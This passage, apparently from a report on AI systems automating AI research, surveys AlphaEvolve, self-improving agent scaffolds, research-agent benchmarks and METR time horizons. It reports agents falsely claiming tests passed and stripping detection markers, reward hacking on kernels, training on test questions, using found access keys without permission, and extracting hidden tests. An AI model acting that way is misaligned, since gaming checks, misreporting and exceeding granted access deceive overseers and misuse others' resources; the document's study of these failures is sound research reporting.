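Improving the searcher by trial and error would also have taken an enormous amount of computation. Testing one controller design requires an entire search, which in this case meant 12,800 training runs, so comparing a hundred designs would take 1.28 million. Shared weights and early stopping reduce the computation but make the scores less reliable. When Li and Talwalkar compared four architectures found by DARTS, the one that led after 100 passes through the data came last after 600. The small-scale experiments behind frontier models carry a similar risk of ranking designs wrongly.

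Searching a fixed list of options also stops producing improvements eventually. On the easiest of Bergstra and Bengio's datasets, experiments with four or eight random trials often did as well as much larger ones, so there was almost nothing left to find. Further progress required a longer or better list, which people had to write. Real and colleagues considered this a burden that undermined AutoML's aim of saving researchers' time. Their own system needed much less human design, but unlike EURISKO and the Gödel machine, it was not meant to improve itself. They cited Lenat's and Schmidhuber's work on self-improving programs and wrote that they had "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement", meaning that their system used evolution to improve learning algorithms while people improved the evolutionary procedure itself.

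These limits explain why a decade of successful searches produced no runaway improvement. In the arithmetic that Good's argument left open, each search produced a one-time gain, and the next gain depended on human work or more computing.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster list architecture search separately from recursive self-improvement, which they call "currently theoretical". They consider automatically creating training data a standard part of building frontier models, but describe AI that improves its own architecture and code as "still in its infancy".

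The older search methods have become ordinary tools. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) teaches Bayesian optimisation and Hyperband to economists and includes a notebook for running successive halving. This shows that the methods have spread beyond AI research, though a teaching text doesn't show how many people use them.

*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on automation in AI research, describes AutoML platforms that link routine steps such as checking data, selecting a model, tuning it and monitoring its performance. It estimates that modern tuning methods often save around a factor of ten compared with a naive grid search. The essay argues that such tools already form a recursive process in a looser sense, because researchers use them to make better AI, including better tools. People still have to decide what to build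 next, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup. Language-model agents can now do the same tuning and can also write new candidates that no one specified in advance.

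## Language models that write the candidates, 2023–2026

Random changes to a program rarely improve it. AutoML-Zero had to test thousands of tiny algorithms a second to find the few that worked, and small changes to EURISKO's longer rules almost always produced nonsense. A language model trained on a lot of code makes better guesses. When asked to speed up a program, it usually proposes a change that runs and has some reason behind it. Model-written program search, the second of the six forms, relies on these guesses.

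### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced an early system of this kind, FunSearch, in 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three forming a line. A language model wrote short functions that ranked the points. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line of three, and scored each function by the size of the final set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

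Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its successor in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, and a few thousand samples are enough. It works like this:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
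2. AlphaEvolve takes a "parent" program and a few other good ones from its database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. One of Google's Gemini models replies with an edit, which names a block of code and gives its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the scoring function. It can start with small, cheap tests so that faulty programs drop out early.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents in turn.

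If the system always built on the best program so far, the database would soon fill with near-copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques that prevent this. One divides the programs into "islands" that develop separately, and the other, MAP-Elites, keeps good programs of different types, such as short and long ones.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see what each contributed. Results were clearly worse when every edit started from the original program or when a single small model wrote all the edits. A better language model therefore makes a better AlphaEvolve. A feedback loop would also need AlphaEvolve to make better language models.

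AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found its method indirectly, by making a series of 15 edits to a program that searches for such methods. The edits changed how that program measured and corrected its errors. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

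### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by splitting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and experts had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve rewrote these rules and timed each version on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers worked with. The other half served to test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%.

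The two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. A 100-day training run now takes 99 days. The computation needed to reach GPT-2's loss is estimated to fall by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the computation needed for other results falls at the same rate, the field saves 1% every four days.

The saving in labour was proportionally much larger. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the old figure as weeks. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips too, though software used later in the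 design process caught them independently.

Gemini models had thus made Gemini slightly cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. The effect on that version is also indirect, since a 1% cheaper training run improves a model's coding only if the company spends the savings on improving it. The researchers propose a more direct route, training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's output.

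A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips, but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. It reported that Klarna, a payments company, had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Gains are probably larger on code that experts have tuned less thoroughly. The method does not depend on Google's own software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open reimplementation, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

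### Karpathy's training script

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried a simpler version of the loop on nanochat, his project for training small language models. He called it autoresearch. A coding agent edits the training script, trains a model, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text outside its training data. Over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026).

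The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy then applied its 20 changes to one with 24. Improvements found on small models often disappear on larger ones, but gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post relaying his results, reports that these carried over. The time needed to match GPT-2 on a set of standard tests fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. This figure covers all the changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed on the larger model.

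Two of the changes corrected oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a group of weights that lacked regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Many others were probably ordinary tuning. Garry's List reproduces the log of another run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, and most of them adjusted a number, such as the batch size or a learning rate. An AutoML program could have made the same adjustments if someone had listed them as options, but the agent did not need such a list.

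Shortly before the experiment, people had cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a different dataset. That percentage reduction was more than twice the agent's. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent did more tuning and made some changes to the architecture, which cut the time to 1.65 hours. This second gain therefore depended partly on ideas that other people had already worked out.

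The larger model was still tiny by commercial standards and took hours to train on a single machine. METR (2026) classifies both this experiment and AlphaEvolve's kernel speedups as anecdotes about AI accelerating AI research.

### Agents that edit their own code

Karpathy's agent improved a training script but not itself. Other researchers have used a language model to improve an agent's scaffold, the code that calls the model. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues started with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own code. They scored each improver by the average result of the programs it improved. Later improvers did better than the first when GPT-4 wrote the code, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. Some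 of the GPT-4 improvers used known search methods such as genetic algorithms. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It accepts changes based on tests, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required proofs. The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, identifies a weakness, and has the agent rewrite its own code to fix it. The new version joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, classify the result as a tree, since any archived agent can have several descendants. A mediocre agent may therefore still lead to a good one several rounds later.

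The first agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench problems it was given, which are real faults in open-source software, and its best descendant solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to try several solutions before choosing one. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

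Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. Its gains tapered off sooner, which suggests that the better agents were also better at modifying agents. Yudkowsky's definition requires this kind of feedback, although here it affected only the scaffold. The benchmarks measured skill at modifying agents only indirectly, because they test skill at fixing software.

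Some of the agents cheated. One reported that its tests had passed when it had never run them. The researchers then added a check that looked for special markers in the agent's output to detect such false reports. One descendant got a perfect score on this check by removing the markers. Four decades earlier, EURISKO's heuristic H59 had exploited its scoring in a similar way by getting itself credited with other rules' discoveries.

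### AIDE² and the test for acceleration

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, keeps its scoring out of reach more carefully. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, published in September. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to a target or improving another agent's prompts. It edits the code, sees a public score, edits again, and hands in one solution when its budget in dollars runs out. The system grades that solution on hidden data, and the average over all tasks is the agent's own grade:

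g(agent) = (hidden score on task 1 + … + hidden score on task T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of earlier versions and rewrites the inner agent's code. The rewrite stays only if it raises the grade. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher grade means more progress for the same money, which Srikanth and colleagues call research efficiency.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to select the rewrites.

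| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 rewrites | After 85 rewrites | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains are real but vary by task. On FML-Bench, the final agent only equalled the human-built one. On the programming contests, it did far better than the human-built agent, but that agent was a weak baseline because it had done no better than the starting agent. On the weather task, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, both improved agents found nearly the same solution in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the human-built one came close to it in at most one.

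Much of the improvement came from using the budget better. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the whole history of its work into each prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to 50 times smaller. It also contains at least one useless part, a rule for choosing the final solution that never changed a choice in the benchmark runs.

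The 8-day run did not test whether improvement speeds itself up, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting instead of handing it over to the improved agents. Successes also did not come faster as the run went on. The system accepted rewrites 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which is five of the first 47 proposals and two of the remaining 52.

Srikanth and colleagues addressed the question with a separate "ignition test". They put the agent from rewrite 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 rewrites from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites and the human-built one after about 40, but results varied so much between runs that they call the test inconclusive. They considered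 a decisive test too expensive, since every extra run repeats the whole outer loop.

### What stays fixed, and why gains flatten

These systems differ in what they rewrite, but none changes the weights of the model that writes the code, and people choose every goal.

| System | What the loop rewrites | What proposes the changes | What scores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The parts of a program that the user marks | Gemini models | A function the user writes |
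| Autoresearch | A training script | A coding agent | Prediction of unseen text |
| STOP | The improver's own code | GPT-4, run by the latest improver | Average results on set tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | An agent from the archive | Coding benchmarks |
| AIDE², 8-day run | A research agent's code | A human-built agent | Hidden scores on set tasks |

A scaffold can make up for some weaknesses in a model. On the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored 1,858 with AIDE²'s final scaffold, beating the much stronger Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold. But on the machine-learning competitions, Fable 5 did not clearly improve with the final scaffold. A scaffold can only help a model use abilities it has, and a strong model may already use them well on some tasks.

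A few early fixes often bring most of the improvement. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) examines agents that repeatedly revise how they store and retrieve information. In three of the runs, 29 of the 31 clear gains came before the agent had switched on semantic retrieval, which finds notes by meaning. But one agent, working on a different benchmark, made 9 of its 21 gains after switching it on.

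Gains from later steps are also harder to distinguish from luck. The same paper measured how much a score changes when an identical system repeats a test. In the same three runs, 33 of the 60 changes that the loop accepted had score gains within this random variation. Some may have helped slightly, but others probably did nothing, and the loop built on them anyway. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky grade could send their outer loop in the wrong direction.

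Fixes can also interfere with one another. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a customer-service agent for online shopping that still had 36 accuracy failures, spread across 16 categories, after its second round of changes. The next two rounds added rules for these rare cases, and the new rules interacted with existing ones. *Sports Agent* (2026) shows a similar plateau, with the agent's score rising from 78.2 to 89.5 over the first 19 versions of the scaffold and not improving over the next 11.

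These results don't prove that such loops must stop. A new model, a wider choice of tasks or a better test could start the gains again, but in these experiments people would have to supply those changes.

### The evaluator as the limit

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, sorting systems by what they improve and how closely people supervise them. They found that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is most reliable. They rank proof checkers highest, which never accept a false proof. Running the code ranks second; it is dependable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, such as a language model that grades essays, rank third, and a model's confidence in its own answer ranks last. The evaluators in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve belong to the top two levels.

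Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tasks with reliable tests may also be easier for language models for other reasons, including that developers can train models on them more effectively. Chen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which models from three providers revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, but it rose again when the models received a single outside check in the third round.

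About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² rejected on their hidden grades had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a system that trusted that score would have accepted them. The hidden grades may also have discouraged cheating. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels in isolation, then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half of its apparent speedup. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although the grades did not measure it. They could not tell which rewrites caused the drop.

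A third of the cases still failed, and good evaluators take a lot of work to build. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes work that depends on experiments by hand. Even in mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. With AlphaEvolve writing the programs, much of the experts' work had shifted to specifying what made a program good.

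Even a perfect evaluator measures progress only towards the goal it was built for. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop can be honest and stable even when its question is no longer worth answering. An agent that shortens nanochat's training by another minute gets a better score even if no one needs nanochat to train any faster.

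## Agents that carry out research tasks, 2024–2026

AlphaEvolve and similar systems propose edits to a program while a fixed loop does everything else. A research agent controls more of the process. It can read papers, install software, choose an experiment, look at the result and change its plan, often over many hours. This is research execution, the third of the six forms. People still set the goal, and in most of the controlled tests they also decide how to score the result.

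### Reproducing papers and building models

CORE-Bench, released in September 2024, tests whether an agent can do a basic research task, running someone else's code. The agent receives the code behind a published paper, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the output. The best agent at the time used GPT-4o and scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks, according to *Automating AI Research* by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In December 2025, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared the benchmark solved.

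OpenAI's MLE-bench is harder because the agent has to build something of its own. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset. An agent succeeds if its entry would have earned at least a bronze medal. OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 16.9% of the competitions in October 2024, and by February 2026 an agent built on Gemini 3 had succeeded in 64.4%.

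METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended engineering problems, such as speeding up a kernel. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents found quick gains but made poor use of extra time. That weakness has since shrunk, and METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

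A high score on such a benchmark can overstate how useful the work is. On SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs that the Darwin Gödel Machine worked on, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview. But METR's *Notes* page reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That finding dates from March 2026 and covers the agents of that time. The tests check whether the bug is gone, but they don't cover much of what maintainers care about.

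### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same assignment. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without a GPU, and has to make it run as fast as possible. Clark lists the average speedups over the original code:

| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
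| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

For comparison, Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

That estimate doesn't cover how far a person would get with more time. Speedups multiply, and 52 is a little less than 4 × 4 × 4, so a person who could find a fourfold gain every four to eight hours would reach 52× in about 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder to find, so it would probably take longer, but it could still take only days.

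The result also doesn't mean that Claude could make frontier training 52 times faster. One person can make the test program four times faster within a day, so it started out far from optimized. AlphaEvolve gained far less on a kernel that Google's experts had already tuned.

This kind of assignment suits an agent well. The agent does not have to decide whether a faster version of this program is worth having, and it can measure its own progress with a single number. It can therefore try many ideas and drop the bad ones with little effort. Small gains show up in the score, so the agent can see when an approach is promising, and fixed checks catch changes that break the program.

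The same features help developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and a computer can supply one automatically by timing a program or running its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the rapid gains in coding and mathematics to these automatic rewards. Choosing a research direction provides no such reward, because success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

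### Post-training another model

PostTrainBench is closer to the actual work of building AI. The agent receives a base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, ten hours and one high-end GPU. It has to find or create training data, choose a training method, run it and submit the finished model. Pairing each of four base models, which have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks gives 28 assignments.

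The developers of the four base models have also published post-trained versions, which serve as the human standard. In the first results, from March, the best agent averaged 23.2% and the developers' versions 51.1% (*PostTrainBench*, 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%, and TrainExplorer, a specialised team of agents running on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, had reached 39.0% (*TrainExplorer*, 2026). The base models average 7.5% before post-training, so in eight months the best agents went from achieving about 36% of the developers' improvement to about 72%. The November comparison did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

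| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (BFCL) | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
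| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

Agents beat the developers only on function calls, where a model must produce a command in exactly the right format. They did worst relative to the developers on open-ended requests and competition mathematics. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' training added fewer points, so a point on the science questions counts about three times as much as a point on function calls.

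The agent has an easier task than the developers did, because it makes a separate model for each benchmark and can neglect all other abilities, while the developers made one general-purpose model that has to do well at everything. But the agent has only ten hours and one GPU, far less than the developers had. PostTrainBench therefore measures how well an agent can do a small, targeted version of the developers' job.

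TrainExplorer's human designers also contributed to its lead. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 31.7% with the same GLM-5.2 model. It tended to settle on a familiar training method and then adjust the details. TrainExplorer's designers gave their agents a library of more than 300 papers to use in drawing up a list of strategies, and had them change one component at a time so the agents could tell which changes helped. In a test on the smallest base model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the library and to 34.2% without the single-change rule.

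*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) mentions several other systems that raise scores by organising the agent's work. RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model on successful attempts and build the skill into its weights. Post-training would then improve an agent's ability to do post-training, which is a step towards a feedback loop.

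PostTrainBench contains no such loop, because a model with 4 billion weights that has become better at school mathematics can't take over from the agent that trained it. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the developers' finished model and submitting it. Others found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data.

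### An open problem in AI safety

In all of these tests, people already knew how to do the job. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a problem that has no established solution. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small-scale version of this, in which a weak "teacher" model supervises a stronger "student" by labeling its training examples. The teacher makes many mistakes, and researchers look for ways the student can learn to do the task well anyway.

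Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if all its labels were correct. If the student gets 70% after learning from the teacher, it has closed half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. At 80% its PGR would be 1, meaning the teacher's mistakes had not lowered its score.

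The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion, and both came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached a PGR of 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

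The agents did most of what is normally called research. They proposed hypotheses, tested them with small experiments, trained models, read the logs to find out why something had failed, and posted their findings to a shared forum. Some of their methods are simple. One, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on the rest. Another, which reached 0.75, keeps only the examples whose labels fit how the student already groups them internally. Wen and colleagues write that they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail.

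People chose the problem, the two models and the measure of success. They built datasets that would be hard to cheat on, provided working code for the older methods, and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without assigned directions, nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower PGR. Claude Code had likewise rarely left its first strategy on PostTrainBench.

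More detailed instructions didn't help, however. When the team imposed a fixed sequence from idea to plan to full experiment, the agents did worse than with no prescribed workflow, because they started expensive training runs before testing whether the idea was sound. They also did much worse when given a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The team saw these effects during development and did not confirm them at full scale. The results suggest that people helped mainly by spreading the agents across different research directions, and could let the agents plan each experiment themselves.

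The agents' figure of 0.97 and the researchers' 0.23 come from unequal conditions. At eight hours a day, two people work 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a shorter account of the experiment, describes the human work as "iterating on four of the most promising generalization methods from prior research", whereas the agents were free to invent new methods. The result shows that a well-funded group of agents can far outdo a week of careful tuning by experts, but two researchers might also have done much better than 0.23 with seven weeks and the same freedom.

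The agents also exploited being able to submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained a model many times with different random numbers and kept the highest-scoring version. Others worked out the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. In a separate programming task, where the student model was supposed to learn to recognise correct solutions, agents ran the solutions to see which worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. A limit on submissions stopped them only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

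For this reason Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on tasks the agents had not developed them for. The best method worked for both mathematics and programming. The other worked for mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse in programming.

In the last test, the team applied one of the agents' successful methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It was the only method they tried on this model, and its PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment was not the highest. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The method needs the student to have fairly clear preferences before training, and on this data the preferences were weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely, so a better attempt might succeed.

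### Choosing the next step

Even with a fixed goal, a researcher has to keep deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on 129 such decisions from research work. Its essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% to 64%.

The moments were not a random sample of researchers' decisions, so the percentages may not apply to those decisions in general. If a set like this contains many moments at which a person chose badly, for example, a model can score better than the person without making better decisions overall. This matters less when comparing an older model with a newer one, because both are tested on the same moments. The rise is therefore stronger evidence that Claude is improving than the 64% is that Claude chooses well.

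Wen and colleagues question how much good taste matters at this level. An elegant idea may lose to a plain one, and if experiments take little time and compute, it may be enough to try many ideas and keep what works. This argument is strongest for small models, which their agents could train in under two hours, because nobody can try dozens of ideas when each training run takes months.

### Time horizons

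Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark becomes uninformative once models get nearly everything right. METR therefore measures tasks by how long they take people. It has skilled people do a wide range of mostly software tasks, records their times, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

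Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1, it succeeds at 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish them much faster.

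In Clark's summary, the record rises from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 collection took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, as a result, the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

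Cheating made the measurements even less certain. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task the model used its trial submissions to hide code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

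For the November report, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. That is closer to three and a half eight-hour days than to the full working week Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times are still estimates.

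METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the METR data, allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

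Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the jump from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within this easier range, while the more recent gains fall outside it.

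It is unclear whether horizons on well-defined tasks carry over to everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by METR's data are extrapolations, so the method may account for some of the difference. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general ranking of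 AI capabilities.

Real assignments are often vague. They depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and people disagree about what a good result would look like. METR's tasks mostly avoid these difficulties, because METR could not otherwise score them consistently. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence that a model can carry out several days of well-specified work about half of the time, but much weaker evidence that it can do several days of a researcher's actual work.

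### Choosing the problem

METR's November report also includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design a new evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff rated the proposals. According to Newsroom America, the staff did not consider any of the proposals useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while those of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

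There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Ideally, a test of problem choice would involve having a model and a group of researchers each pick a project, funding both, and comparing the results after a year or more, but by then the model would be obsolete. Reviewers can rate proposals immediately, but they may misjudge which ones will succeed, especially unusual ones.

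Designing evaluations matters especially because the other experiments depend on it. Wen and colleagues expect that, as agents take over proposing and testing ideas, the bottleneck in safety research will become finding measures that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws in them. In their own experiment, the agents repeatedly found such flaws before the researchers did. An AI that could design good measures would take over people's main contribution to that result.

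Clark considers it possible that AI can already automate all of AI engineering, but does not think it can yet invent radical new ideas. How much this would slow AI development depends on what most AI research consists of. Clark thinks the field advances mainly by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, an AI without radical ideas could still push the field forward, though more slowly than one that had them. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that models can be inventive when the question is clear and a proof can be checked, but they don't show whether models can pick the right question.

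### The full path to a frontier model

The tests cover separate parts of the work. CORE-Bench starts from finished research code, Anthropic's speed test from a finished training program, and PostTrainBench from an already pretrained base model. None of them requires an agent to assemble the data for a frontier model, choose its architecture, pretrain it and complete the remaining work before release.

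An assignment in PostTrainBench uses ten GPU-hours, while a two-month training run on 50,000 chips uses 72 million. During a run that long, chips fail, training can become unstable, and someone has to decide whether a strange reading is harmless or a reason to stop.

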